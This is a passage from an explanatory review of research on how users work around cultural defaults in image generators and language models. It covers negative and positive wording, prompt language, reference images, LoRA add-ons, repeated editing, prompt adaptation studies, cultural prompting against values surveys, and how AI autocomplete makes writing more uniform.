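The results from Gautam and colleagues offer some support for positive wording. In all three open models, single words with the opposite meaning, such as "dirty" in place of "clean", worked better than "no" or "not". In FLUX.2, opposite words scored 0.058 and "no" or "not" scored 0.027. This is only a rough test, because both scores are very low and the opposite-word group includes prompts that still mention the unwanted object, such as one in which a tiger "is absent" from a jungle.

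A positive description such as "tired expression" is more specific than "not smiling", which rules out only one expression, but it can also fail. P07's longer prompt said that her café owner looked "quite tired", yet the blonde women in the images often smiled anyway. That detail came in the last sentence of the prompt. Black Forest Labs suggests putting a detail that the model keeps missing near the start and making it more specific. Heavy eyelids and a closed mouth might have worked better, although that advice is for FLUX and P07 was using Stable Diffusion.

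In *Inclusive AI Images for Learning*, an article for training course designers, Tucker (2026) reports that phrases such as "average weight" helped counter the slender default in pictures of a Greek woman outside a café. But no image model Tucker tried could show someone writing with their left hand. Even when one prompt mentioned the left hand twice, the woman in the picture wrote with her right.

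A positive description also requires users to choose what should appear in place of the unwanted feature, which a prohibition does not. The obvious equivalent of "no glasses" is a bare face, but "no white person" has no obvious equivalent, so P04 had to name another group.

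## Switching language, supplying pictures and editing results

Some users switch from rewording their English prompts to writing in the culture's own language, attaching a picture, or asking for changes to a picture they already have.

### What an encoder learns from other languages

A user might type the Hindi word for "wedding" to get an image of an Indian wedding without specifying "Indian". Whether this works depends largely on how the text encoder learned Hindi.

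Developers can train an encoder on translations to turn "wedding" and its Hindi equivalent into similar numbers. The better this training works, the less those numbers depend on the language of the prompt, so the Hindi prompt should produce the same default as the English one. Other encoders learned some Hindi only because their training data happened to include Hindi captions. They weren't trained to match the two words, so the Hindi word stays associated with the pictures that had Hindi captions, most of which probably came from India.

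*Navigating Cultural Chasms* (Ventura, Ben-David and colleagues, 2025) compared both kinds of encoder. Six models generated four pictures for each prompt. The prompts covered up to 200 concepts, such as food, a king or the police, in up to ten languages. One kind of prompt translated only the concept and kept "a photo of" in English. Another stayed in English and named the nationality, as in "a photo of Russian food".

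For each language, they checked which of ten nationalities the pictures resembled most. Stable Diffusion 2.1, whose encoder had no special training on translations, got all ten right with both kinds of prompt. AltDiffusion, whose encoder did have that training, got eight right with one kind and five with the other. The paper argues that naming the nationality in English makes up for such an encoder, but it gives the lower figure for those prompts, so it is unclear which figure belongs to which kind. When AltDiffusion got translated prompts wrong, the best match was always American or German. This fits Shi and colleagues' finding that, with the same model, an explicit cultural phrase worked far better than a bare noun in the local language.

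A single letter can change the culture an image depicts. Adding one Arabic, Russian or German letter to the prompt "a photo of a king" made Stable Diffusion give the king features of that letter's culture. The team also had a vision-language model name the country each set of pictures came from. Averaged over models and prompt types, it was right for 74% of the Russian sets and 69% of the Hindi ones, but only 25% of the Spanish ones. Spanish shares nearly all its letters with English, which may explain part of the gap, though Greek (37%) and Hebrew (33%), which have their own alphabets, scored about the same as French (36%).

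In Stable Diffusion 2.1, however, the more of the prompt was in another language, the less closely the pictures matched the request. An Arabic prompt for a camera might produce a picture that looks Arab but contains no camera. With these older models, it was safer to name the nationality in English.

### When the language and the words disagree

People often write in their own language about somebody else's country, so the language suggests one culture and the words another. Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026), in *SoS* (short for "surface over semantics"), tested which has more influence. They asked seven open models for pictures of people with 171 cultural identities, in 14 languages. Native speakers translated simple prompts such as "A photo of a German person", and the seed stayed the same throughout. Each picture then received a score:

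score = similarity to the average picture of the named identity − similarity to the average picture from prompts in that language

Suppose a prompt in Finnish asks for a picture of a Kenyan man. The score is positive if the result is closer to the other pictures of Kenyans, and negative if it is closer to the other pictures from Finnish prompts, regardless of whom those prompts asked for.

Six of the seven models had negative averages, from −0.007 for Kandinsky 3 to −0.048 for Stable Diffusion XL. AltDiffusion averaged 0.05, as expected from an encoder that represents translations similarly. But in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which its developers had not explicitly trained it on, its images still depended more on the prompt's language than on its words.

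The paper reports that each of the other six models has a "strong" tendency to follow the language for at least two of the languages. But it defines "strong" as being in the lowest quarter of all combinations of model and language, so some combinations would qualify however small the effect was.

Prompts written in Finnish often produced snowy forests, although almost none of them asked for pictures of Finns. One Stable Diffusion model put trees in more than 68% of its pictures from Finnish prompts. More than a fifth of Stable Diffusion 3's pictures from Amharic prompts had descriptions with words such as "arid", "sandy" or "bush".

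Other results look more like failures to process the prompt. Kandinsky 3 often produced butterflies and dreamlike scenes from prompts in Hindi, Arabic, Japanese and three other languages. A model that drew butterflies for everybody would also get a negative score, so the score alone can't show that a model associates a language with a culture.

The researchers also generated pictures from intermediate layers of two text encoders. The scores were mostly close to zero in the early layers and became more negative later. But in Kandinsky 3, the scores for European languages moved back towards zero from the 20th layer onwards, while those for most of the Asian languages fell further. The researchers suggest that an encoder with too little exposure to a language relies on superficial cues, and that better multilingual training might reduce the problem. That would help a Finn who wants a picture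 of a Kenyan, but not one who writes in Finnish to make the picture look Finnish, although at present doing so may mainly add snow.

Switching language may have no direct effect on the image model in products such as DALL·E 3 and Imagen 4, because their rewriters translate prompts into English.

One artist in the study by de Groote and Riccio, a Chinese creative writer identified as P06, tried switching her prompts to Chinese. She wanted a picture of Chinese men placing a small cup of baijiu, a strong grain spirit, in front of a tombstone. Stable Diffusion 3 gave the men Westernised hair, and she struggled to get the small cups. This is slightly surprising because Holtermann and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion 3 strongly follows the language of a prompt. Perhaps the website translated her prompts before the model received them, or the language influenced the scene in general without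 determining details such as hair.

Naming an object in the right language helps little if the model's training data included few pictures of it. *On the Cultural Gap in Text-to-Image Generation* (2023) describes this problem in the much older Stable Diffusion 1.4, which left out things that were rare in its training data, such as tea ceremonies, arched bridges and lotus flowers. Raters gave 26% of the model's pictures on the paper's test the lowest possible score.

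### Showing the model a picture

A photograph of a baijiu cup shows its size, shape and glaze at once. Describing them would take several sentences, and the model might still get the cup wrong. Many systems therefore accept a reference image. In a common design, an image encoder turns the reference into numbers, which the generator uses together with those from the prompt. Some products let the user set how strongly the reference influences the output.

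A user who supplies a reference picture no longer needs the right word, but has to know the culture well enough to choose the right picture. Nothing in a photograph marks which parts of it matter, so if it shows a cup on a plastic tablecloth, the tablecloth may turn up in the result. Cropping the photograph helps, as does saying in the prompt which part of it to use.

*InkIdeator* (2026), a study of a tool for Chinese-style design, reports that using a Chinese painting as an image prompt can bring the results closer to the aesthetics of Chinese painting. But one participant noticed that the birds were missing from one of the more successful pictures, and another complained that the colours in a different picture were too heavy and looked more like a Western colour scheme.

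### Training a small add-on

A user who needs the same cup in many pictures can train an add-on for the model. The usual kind is a LoRA (short for "low-rank adaptation"), which leaves the model's own weights W unchanged and learns a correction to them:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a 1,000 by 1,000 table, it contains a million numbers. B might be 1,000 by 8 and A 8 by 1,000, so training has to set only 16,000 numbers. The user collects captioned pictures of the cup, often a few dozen, and training adjusts B and A until the model can produce similar pictures.

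Training an add-on takes much more work than attaching a photograph. The user needs a model with downloadable weights or a service that offers training, suitable hardware or the money to rent it, and a well-chosen set of pictures. If every cup in the set stands on a red cloth, the add-on will probably reproduce the cloth along with the cup.

Shi and colleagues tried a related idea, adding a small trained module to two models, but it had no clear advantage over an explicit phrase in the prompt. An add-on therefore makes most sense for things that no phrase seems to produce, such as P06's cups.

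### Editing the same picture several times

Users can edit a picture that is nearly right, but errors can build up over repeated edits because, from the second edit onwards, the model is working on its own output. If each edit preserved 90% of the correct details (an invented figure), five edits would preserve about 59% of them (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

In *Exposing Blindspots*, Seo, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested repeated editing with five open models. They first generated pictures for six countries from prompts such as "Traditional house in Kenya, photorealistic", covering 36 subjects that included clothing, staple foods and landmarks. They then told an editing model to change the picture to represent a traditional house in Kenya, and repeated the instruction on each result for five rounds.

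Seventeen people each judged pictures only of a country they had inside knowledge of, with two judges for India and three for each other country. They saw the original next to the results of the first, third and fifth edits, and rated image quality and cultural representation from 1 to 5. The human score is the average of the two ratings. The team also calculated CLIPScore, a standard automatic measure of how well a picture matches a text.

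The following table shows the change from the original to the fifth edit, averaged over the five editors.

| Country | Human score | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|
| China | −50% | −0.4% |
| India | −20% | +0.5% |
| Kenya | −17% | +0.4% |
| Korea | −47% | +0.6% |
| Nigeria | −55% | +1.6% |
| United States | −54% | +1.0% |

The paper reports that the human score fell by 44.2% overall and CLIPScore rose by 0.7%. Its detailed results, which the table uses, imply that the human score fell by 41%. For India, the paper's text reports a fall of 49.5%, which is inconsistent with those results. Human scores fell by about half for four of the editors, but by only 3% for Stable Diffusion 3.5. For most editors, the steepest drop came between the first and third edits.

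It is hard to tell how much of this decline is a loss of cultural fidelity, because the human score also includes image quality. An automatic measure of aesthetic quality fell too, from at least 4.0 to about 3.0, so the decline showed up in at least one of the standard metrics, though not in all of them. Repeated editing seems to damage pictures in general. The American pictures deteriorated about as much as the Nigerian ones, even though the same study found that these models produce American-looking pictures when a prompt names no country.

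But the cultural ratings must also have been low. For Nigeria, four of the five editors ended with human scores of 1.5 or less. Since a quality rating cannot be below 1, those four editors' average cultural ratings cannot have been above 2.

Seo and colleagues describe the study as a stress test, not a full model of how people use these systems. They repeated the same instruction without identifying a fault, and what they requested was already supposed to be in the first picture. Most users would point out a specific problem and stop once the editor had fixed it.

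Another of the team's experiments is closer to that. They started with a green mannequin on a white background and added a local background, text in the local script, food, clothes and accessories, one at a time. Image quality still declined as the edits accumulated, and was lowest after the accessories were added. The text often came out as gibberish. A user can probably avoid some of this damage by going back to the original picture and putting all the corrections into one instruction.

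### Asking an editor to adapt a picture to a country

A teacher in Japan might want to replace the Christmas trees on an American counting worksheet with something more familiar to pupils. Khanuja, Ramamoorthy and colleagues call this kind of adaptation "image transcreation" in *An image speaks a thousand words, but can everyone listen?* (2024). They tested it for seven countries on about 600 pictures of single things, such as foods and animals, and 100 pictures from worksheets and children's stories.

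Researchers compared three methods of adapting a picture to a country's culture. The simplest gave the picture to an editor called InstructPix2Pix and told it to make the image culturally relevant to the country. In the second, one model captioned the picture, a language model adapted the caption to the country, and an image editor changed the picture to match. The third used the adapted caption to search for an existing image from the country's websites.

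People from each country rated the results. An adaptation counted as successful if the picture had visibly changed, still belonged to the same category and had become more relevant to the country. With the pictures of single things, the best method succeeded 5% of the time for Nigeria and 30% for Japan. With the worksheets and stories, no method succeeded for Portugal.

The direct instruction did worst at making pictures more relevant. Raters gave its results the lowest score for visible change in 40% to 60% of cases. When the editor did change something, it often added national emblems. To adapt a picture of an Indian cotton field for Japan, it inserted cherry blossom and several copies of Mount Fuji. It also covered a hamburger, which was already American, in the colours of the American flag.

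Raters also complained about emblems, but their instructions had mentioned flags, Mount Fuji and cherry blossom as examples, so these comments are not independent evidence. Raters from Turkey also found many turkeys (the bird), which the instructions had not mentioned.

The caption method can fail even when the language model's suggestions are sensible. For a worksheet with a cupcake and an ice cream, the model suggested gulab jamun and kulfi, two Indian sweets, but the image editor apparently could not draw them. Searching for existing images improved cultural relevance most often, though some results were irrelevant. A user who can find a good photograph may therefore do better to supply it as a reference than to rely on an editor to work out what suits the country.

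The editors in that study are now old, but newer ones have behaved similarly. In another part of *Exposing Blindspots*, the researchers asked two 2025 editors to change pictures into the style of a given country. Qwen-Image-Edit often changed the colours or added symbols, such as flags laid over the picture, but left clothes, buildings and signs largely as they were. Pictures adapted to other countries often became drawings or paintings, while those adapted to the United States stayed photographic. The word "style" may encourage painting, but it doesn't explain this difference, since the instruction for the United States used it too.

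The researchers also object that people in the pictures often kept their original skin colour and features when the target was an African or Asian country. This is less clearly a fault, because the test was meant to change the setting but preserve the person's identity.

More recent editors have only a small lead on one relevant test. *From Evaluation to Evolution* (2026) includes a benchmark for edits involving traditional Chinese culture. GPT-Image-2, Nano Banana Pro and Qwen-Image-3.0 scored between 3.3 and 4.6 on its measures, compared with 3.3 to 4.3 for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, a later version of the editor that Seo and colleagues tested. It is unclear from these scores whether the newest editors still add flags and blossom when an instruction is vague. A test of traditional culture might even give higher scores to images with some of the emblems that a user wants to avoid.

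A more precise instruction leaves less room for emblems. *Culture in Action* (2025), which evaluates pictures of social activities, uses a template that lists what the editor should remove, keep and add. The editor should remove invented or exaggerated elements and anything from the wrong culture or period. It may then have to add one to three types of clothing, a suitable background or the correct interaction. Users can write this kind of instruction themselves if they know which clothes and background are right. But more detail may not be enough. In preliminary trials, Seo and colleagues found that adding cues about the period, context or particular features did not make their adapted pictures much more plausible.

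## What repeated attempts do to prompts and images

A user who dislikes a picture can run the same prompt again and keep the best result, which is selection, or change the prompt in response to the earlier pictures, which is adaptation. Both avoid the damage that builds up when someone edits one picture repeatedly, but they can lose whatever the last picture got right. Their effects are hard to tell apart, because the next picture might have been better even without changing the prompt.

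### What luck alone can do

Let p be the probability that a single picture is acceptable. The probability of getting at least one acceptable picture in n tries is

1 − (1 − p)^n

In an invented example, a user wants three details and the model gets each of them right 60% of the time. The chance that one try gets all three right is p = 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and ten tries give a 91% chance of success, so this user needs to keep trying more than to improve the prompt. If p is only 0.02, ten tries give an 18% chance, and it would take 114 tries to reach 90%.

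Users don't know p, but each failure is evidence that it is low. Someone who starts out thinking that 0.216 and 0.02 are equally likely should be 75% sure of the lower figure after five failures and 90% sure after ten. By then, changing the prompt is probably better than trying it again.

The formula assumes that the tries are independent and that p is the same each time. Suppose instead that the model can't draw half of the things people ask for, and succeeds 40% of the time with the rest. The average success rate is 20%, for which the formula gives an 89% chance of success within ten tries. The true figure is 50%, because half of the requests will never succeed. Compressed models that produce nearly the same picture from every seed cause a similar problem, since ten tries are then little more likely to succeed than one.

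The figure of 0.216 also assumes that the three details are independent. Details that usually appear together in the training pictures will appear together in generated images more often than that. Others may almost never do so. Midjourney, for example, could draw Black African doctors and suffering white children, but not both in one picture.

Selection also requires a user who can recognise the right picture. Someone from outside the culture may simply keep the most attractive one.

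### How often people retry without changing anything

Exact repeats of prompts are common on CivitAI, a platform where people share modified versions of Stable Diffusion. In *Exploring Language Patterns of Prompts in Text-to-Image Generation*, De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic (2025) analysed about six million prompts from October 2023 to April 2024 and report that 40% to 50% were duplicates. Their monthly counts give a slightly wider range, from 40% in the first month to 55% in the last. Some users may have kept the words but changed the model or settings, so a duplicate isn't necessarily a plain retry.

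In written conversations, people more often explain what was wrong. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) classifies user messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. Users asked for another attempt with feedback in about 27% of the messages and without feedback in 5%. One would expect this when the system can see its previous answer.

Researchers can easily miss retries in chat logs because users often retry in a new conversation. In *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026) matched each of 275,635 story requests in WildChat with the most similar earlier one. In 94.2% of the matches, the earlier prompt came from a different conversation. Users had opened a new chat and pasted in an edited version. They also branched off from older versions, so the researchers describe the results as trees.

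Only about 1% of the classified edits involved a character's ethnicity, nationality or culture, such as making two neighbours Filipina. The logs don't show how many of these edits were attempts to correct a default, and some users probably just wanted another version of the story.

### How Midjourney users changed their prompts

*Human Learning by Model Feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2023), an early study of image prompts, found that people's prompts tended to change in the same direction over repeated attempts. The researchers collected prompts from a public Midjourney channel over about five weeks in early 2023, kept 169,620 English prompts that used no reference pictures, and split them into 107,051 threads.

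The researchers counted two consecutive prompts from the same user as one thread if one contained the other, or if the words they shared made up more than 30% of the distinct words across the two. This rule matched the researchers' judgement well on a sample, but it could miss a thorough rewrite. If P01 had replaced "kimono" and most of the words around it with a long description of a silk robe, the rule might have counted the new prompt as a separate thread. Studies of this kind may therefore miss some of the most determined work-arounds.

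Most threads were short, averaging 1.58 prompts. Midjourney answered each prompt with four small pictures, and users could "upscale" one they liked to get a larger version. The researchers treated upscaling as a sign of satisfaction and compared the prompts that led to it with the rest.

| Feature of the prompt | User upscaled a picture | User did not |
|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 16.7 | 14.8 |
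| Share of "magic words" | 10.9% | 9.6% |
| Share of repeated words | 4.0% | 3.5% |
| Perplexity | 2,173 | 2,855 |

"Magic words" are terms such as "8K", "beautiful" and "highly detailed", which are popular in prompts but add little to the scene. Perplexity measures how surprising a language model finds a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p(word | earlier words))

If the model gave every word a probability of 1 in 2,000, the perplexity would be 2,000. A lower value means more predictable wording.

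The team then looked at the 645 threads that had at least ten prompts. From the first prompt to the tenth, the prompts became longer and more predictable, with more magic words and more repetition. Their lengths also converged. Threads whose prompts grew had started with shorter prompts than threads whose prompts shrank, but both groups ended in the same range. Chance variation alone could also explain the different starting lengths, but the growing group would then end up with longer prompts than the other, so the shared end point suggests a real pull towards a certain length.

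Don-Yehiya and colleagues offer two explanations and think both apply. One is that users notice what they forgot to mention. For example, a user sees a picture of a boy and remembers that the boy should be about 18 and typing on a laptop, so the prompt gets longer and its sentences more complex. *Position* (2026), a paper on the limits of giving instructions in ordinary language, describes a similar process in which users start with very little detail and keep adding more when the results fail.

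The other explanation is that users learn which wording the model handles well. Magic words and repetition take up a growing share of the prompt but add almost no information, which is hard to explain if users are only filling in missing details. The fall in perplexity is weaker evidence, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway. Users in a public channel can also see one another's prompts, so some may have copied wording that was popular there without learning anything from their own pictures.

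These effects are small, as the researchers acknowledge. Prompts that led to an upscaled picture were about two words longer than the others. A classifier given only the prompt correctly predicted whether the user had upscaled a picture 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The trends within threads come from 0.6% of all threads, and people who write ten prompts for one picture may not be typical.

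Which explanation is right matters a great deal for culture. If users are supplying missing details, the last prompt describes what they want better than the first, but if they are learning the language that works best with the model, the last prompt may describe it worse.

### Whether changing the prompt helps

Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, provide the best evidence on how much of the improvement comes from adaptation. They divide a user's disappointment into two parts:

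best imaginable result − user's result = (best imaginable result − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − user's result)

No prompt can close the first part, the producibility gap, but a better prompt could close the second, the steerability gap. To measure the steerability gap alone, the team generated a picture with a model, showed it to someone, and asked them to reproduce it with the same model in five tries. This ruled out the producibility gap because the model had already made the picture.

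The study covered ten image models, 277 participants and 554 target pictures. Other people rated the participants' attempts as unsatisfactory 60% of the time. They judged the fifth attempt closer to the target than the first only 62% of the time, where 50% would mean no progress. Depending on the model, that share ranged from 51% to 74%.

Many users described the target picture but received a different one. In 54% of cases, raters thought the user's first prompt described the target better than it described the picture the model generated from it. By the fifth attempt, this had risen to 62%.

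The team also asked a language model for several variations of each user's first prompt, without showing it the target or any of the results. The best variation achieved 52% of the users' improvement when the model made as many rewrites as the user had, and 87% when it made 20.

So at least half of the apparent learning may come from having more chances. But the blind rewrites had more than luck behind them, because the researchers had asked for "more detailed" variations, and adding detail is one of the things users learn to do. The researchers also picked the best rewrite by measuring its likeness to the target, whereas a user has to choose by eye.

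In a separate test, letting people choose the seed as well as the words made no significant difference to how close they came.

### Adapting to a better model

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) generated ten pictures from every prompt and averaged the pictures' scores, which removed most of the effect of luck.

In December 2023, 1,893 people each made at least ten attempts to reproduce a target picture, with a bonus for those who came closest. The researchers randomly assigned them to DALL·E 2, DALL·E 3, or a version of DALL·E 3 in which GPT-4 rewrote their prompts without showing them the changes. None of the systems used earlier attempts when generating a new picture. The researchers scored each picture by its similarity to the target, measured with CLIP.

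People using DALL·E 3 without the rewriter scored higher than those using DALL·E 2. (The researchers told GPT-4 not to change these prompts, which prevented most but not all of the rewriting.) To find out why they scored higher, the researchers reran each group's prompts on both models. The table shows the change in similarity relative to DALL·E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Prompts written by users of | Run on DALL·E 2 | Run on DALL·E 3 |
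|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL·E 3 | +0.0020 (not significant) | +0.0164 |

Running the DALL·E 2 prompts on DALL·E 3 gave 51% of the total gain. Another 48% came from the prompts people wrote after seeing what DALL·E 3 could do (the shares are rounded). Those prompts were 24% longer on average. They gave no clear benefit on DALL·E 2, so a workaround that helps on one model may not help on another.

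Automatic rewriting reduced the gain from 0.0164 to 0.0069, the 58% loss mentioned earlier. GPT-4 often added irrelevant details or slightly changed the meaning.

The 48% is a share of the difference between two models, not of the improvement that users made by trying again. The whole difference was also modest, at about a fifth of a standard deviation. The targets were marketing pictures, graphic designs and photographs of architecture. They weren't chosen to test cultural accuracy, so the result doesn't show whether someone can get a model to draw, for example, the right garment for a funeral. The models also date from 2023 or earlier.

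The later journal version of *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* adds an experiment with very different results. In the summer of 2025, 1,857 people used the same three systems to design logos from short briefs. One brief asked for a logo for a family brewery in Vermont, which had to include a pine tree, hops and barley. Better prompts accounted for only about 7% of the gain from the newer model, an effect too small to distinguish from zero, and automatic rewriting did no detectable harm. A language model judged the logos, because human judges disagreed too much for their ratings to be reliable.

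Cultural requests can resemble either task. Someone who wants a picture of the kitchen they grew up in has a target, and a small error can spoil the result. Someone who wants any believable picture of a Nigerian wedding for a slide has more freedom, although people who know Nigerian weddings will still reject many of the results. Adaptation probably matters more to the first user, and hidden rewriting probably harms them more.

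### Who gets better results

In the experiment with target pictures, the better model improved the weakest results about twice as much as the strongest. Jahani and colleagues found no clear sign that only the people who did best benefited from adapting their prompts, so benefiting doesn't seem to require expertise in prompting.

People with more visual knowledge tend to use a wider vocabulary in their prompts and refer to more artistic styles, while those who know more about AI tend to stay close to the wording of their instructions. None of these experiments tested knowledge of a culture, which should help users notice errors and name missing details.

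### Formulaic prompts and similar pictures

Over months, a community's prompts can become more alike in wording. De Rosa Palmini and Cetinic set aside exact duplicates among CivitAI prompts and looked for near-duplicates, which shared at least 16 of their first 20 words with another prompt. The share of near-duplicates rose from about 70% in late 2023 to over 83% by April 2024.

Much of the change followed the release of the Pony Diffusion XL family of models in January 2024. Its users control image quality with tags such as "score_9" and "score_8_up". These tags had been absent from the prompts, but in February they appeared in almost 40% of them. People wouldn't normally use "score_9" to describe a picture they have in mind, so this is a much clearer case of people adopting a model's language than the small shifts on Midjourney.

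The researchers also used the Vendi score to measure how varied the pictures were. It estimates the effective number of different items in a set, so ten identical pictures score 1 and ten with nothing in common score 10. Months and user groups with more formulaic prompts tended to have less varied pictures (a correlation of −0.54). Among clusters of similar prompts, those with more words in common also produced more similar pictures, though the correlation was weaker (0.33).

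This doesn't show that the formulas caused the sameness. The new models arrived just before both kinds of variety fell, and a model trained on anime and cartoons could make pictures more alike by itself. Some overlap is also inevitable, since people who ask for the same thing should get similar pictures.

The most common formula suggests that quality words may be risky in cultural requests. It combines "masterpiece", "best quality" and "8k" with "1girl" and "blonde hair". The women in the resulting pictures often had blue eyes, and most looked young and light-skinned, although the prompt mentioned none of these traits. The request for blonde hair may explain much of this, but the quality words could also contribute if people mostly used "masterpiece" to label a certain kind of picture. If a user adds such words to improve a picture of a Kenyan grandmother and she becomes younger and paler,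 the user could try removing them.

### What an accepted picture reveals

A thread can end because the user got the right picture or because they settled for one the model draws well. Anyone who saw only P09's last prompt, for example, would think he had wanted a Japanese mountain.

The pictures users accept can be misleading about what they wanted, as the Italian living room example shows. With "in Italy" in the prompt, 75% of the pictures showed a postcard villa and only 8% an ordinary flat. Suppose every user wants the flat and rejects everything else for the first four tries. Only 28% will get a flat in those tries. The rest lose patience and accept the next picture that looks Italian, whether it shows a flat or a villa. About 65% of all accepted pictures will then show a villa.

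A developer who used those choices as training data would conclude that people like villas. Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn more generally that training on upscaled pictures and their prompts could strengthen the model's existing biases if users have adapted to the model, even though the pictures and prompts seem to be free data on what people prefer. In the villa example, such training would make villas more likely and the flat even harder to get.

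Upscaling is a noisy sign that a user likes a picture. People sometimes upscale a picture because it is so bad that it's funny, or to keep a record of their progress. Users upscaled pictures from an average of only 0.4 prompts per thread, so at least 60% of threads contained no upscaled picture. Those users may have given up, or the small version may have been enough. Signs of approval are also rare in chat logs. Only about 1% of the WildChat messages in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* expressed it.

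A changed goal can also be an improvement. *PromptMap* (2025) describes artists who use image generators to develop ideas for projects such as films. They often start with a vague idea and look for inspiration in unexpected results. They also return to earlier attempts, which becomes laborious as the list of pictures grows. If one of them asks for a wedding in Lagos and gets a street party, the street party may be the better idea.

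Researchers can't tell from the final picture whether the user discovered something or gave up. They can find out by recording the user's goal before the first prompt and asking about it again at the end. De Groote and Riccio did the first of these by having each artist describe an ideal image in advance, so we can see how far P09's final image was from the one he described.

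## Working around cultural defaults in written text

Text generators have cultural defaults too, because a story needs names, meals, money, holidays and a variety of English even if the prompt mentions none of them. These defaults are harder to spot than a wrong garment in a picture. A reader may be well into a story set in Mumbai before noticing that the children are in "fifth grade" and that everyone treats moving out at eighteen as normal. Readers may not recognize a social value as a choice, such as the assumption that a grown-up daughter should put her career before her parents.

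This may partly explain why so few of the edits to story requests in Deshmukh and colleagues' chat logs concerned culture.

Some defaults become visible only across many texts. *He's tinkering in his shed while she cries in the kitchen* (McKenna and Tshuma, 2026) reports the results of 112 story prompts given to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot. The stories tended to give men plans and ambitions, and women emotions, relationships and caring roles. They also repeated familiar racial narratives. A user who asks for one story and gets a woman crying in a kitchen can't tell whether this is a default, because any story could include such a scene.

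### Asking a model to answer as someone from a country

The simplest work-around is to tell the model whose point of view to take. Tao, Viberg and colleagues (2023) call this cultural prompting in *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models*. They gave five OpenAI models ten questions from the Integrated Values Surveys, which collect answers from representative samples of people around the world. One question was whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.

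The answers place each country on a map with two axes. One runs from survival values, which emphasise economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which include tolerance of diversity. The other runs from traditional to secular values. A model's answers give it a place on the same map, so the researchers could measure how far it was from each country:

distance = √((x of model − x of country)² + (y of model − y of country)²)

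Researchers first told each model to answer as an average human being, then as an average person born and living in a particular country, for each of 107 countries and territories. When the prompt named no country, the models' answers were closest to those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. The distance between GPT-4o's answers and Finland's was 0.20, compared with 4.10 for Jordan's. Naming Jordan in the prompt cut the 4.10 to 0.36.

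Eren, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, repeated the test on five models with downloadable weights, most of them from 2025. Their instruction was shorter: "You are a citizen of" and the country's name. The table shows average distances. Its first five rows cover the OpenAI models that Tao and colleagues tested.

| Model | No country named | Country named | Reduction |
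|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2.39 | 2.11 | 12% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 3.35 | 2.83 | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 2.69 | 1.65 | 39% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 2.71 | 1.77 | 35% |
| GPT-4o | 2.42 | 1.57 | 35% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 56% |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 29% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 39% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 44% |

Naming the country reduced the average distance in all ten models. It reduced the distance for 71% to 81% of countries in the three GPT-4 models and for 80% in GPT-3, but GPT-3's average reduction was much smaller. The distances are therefore a better guide than the share of countries that improved, which includes even slight improvements.

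For the remaining countries, cultural prompting either didn't help or made things worse on this measure. GPT-4o's distance from Finland rose from 0.20 to 2.43, and its distance from Switzerland from 0.45 to 2.48. Its default was already so close to Finland that almost any change would have increased the distance. But 2.43 is well above the average of 1.57 for named countries, so GPT-4o seems to associate the word "Finland" with the wrong values. Its distance from Taiwan also rose, from 2.40 to 3.94, even though the default left plenty of room for improvement.

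Better wording might close some of the remaining gap. When Eren and colleagues used software to search for a better instruction, the distance for Llama 4 fell from 2.01 to 0.82 on countries the search had not used. But for Llama 3.3, the plain sentence worked best. Writing in the local language looks less promising, because Tao and colleagues cite evidence from 14 countries and languages that it does not bring a model's answers into line with national surveys.

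It is unclear how much this helps someone who wants a story or a speech. A model could answer ten multiple-choice questions like an average Jordanian and still write about a family in Amman who eat pancakes for breakfast. Both teams warn that the results may not carry over to longer writing. The target is also a national average, so users whose views differ from it may get values they don't share. Neither team tested a closed model newer than GPT-4o or any model released in 2026.

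### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

Cultural prompting requires somewhere to type an instruction, which email autocomplete usually lacks. Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) studied writers in that position in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*. They recruited 60 people who had always lived in India and 58 who had always lived in the United States. Each wrote four short pieces in English: one each about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and a request to their boss for two weeks' leave.

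The researchers randomly chose 36 Indian and 29 American participants to receive suggestions from GPT-4o. When the writer paused, up to ten suggested words appeared in grey, and the writer could accept them with the Tab key or keep typing. The first food GPT-4o suggested to Indian writers was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. The first public figure it suggested to them was almost always Western and never the person the writer finally chose.

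The suggestions became more Indian once the text contained enough Indian context. A writer can therefore work around the default by typing the specific details before accepting suggestions.

Suggestions made Indian and American essays on the same topic more alike, raising their average similarity (a cosine, as in the markedness score) from 0.48 to 0.54. The researchers compared essays by people who had suggestions with essays by people who didn't to find the direction of the change. Suggestions moved Indian essays towards ordinary American writing (an effect size of 0.22) more than they moved American essays towards ordinary Indian writing (0.12), though both effects are small. Some of the change was a general loss of variety, since essays from the same country also became more alike.

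Such a shift can be hard to see in the emails requesting leave, because they contain few obvious cultural references. From the text alone, a simple classifier correctly identified the writer as Indian or American for 83% of the emails written without suggestions, but only 60% of those written with them. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the emails written with suggestions. Stock phrases such as "finds you well" were among the most common suggestions, so writers in both countries may have accepted the same ones.

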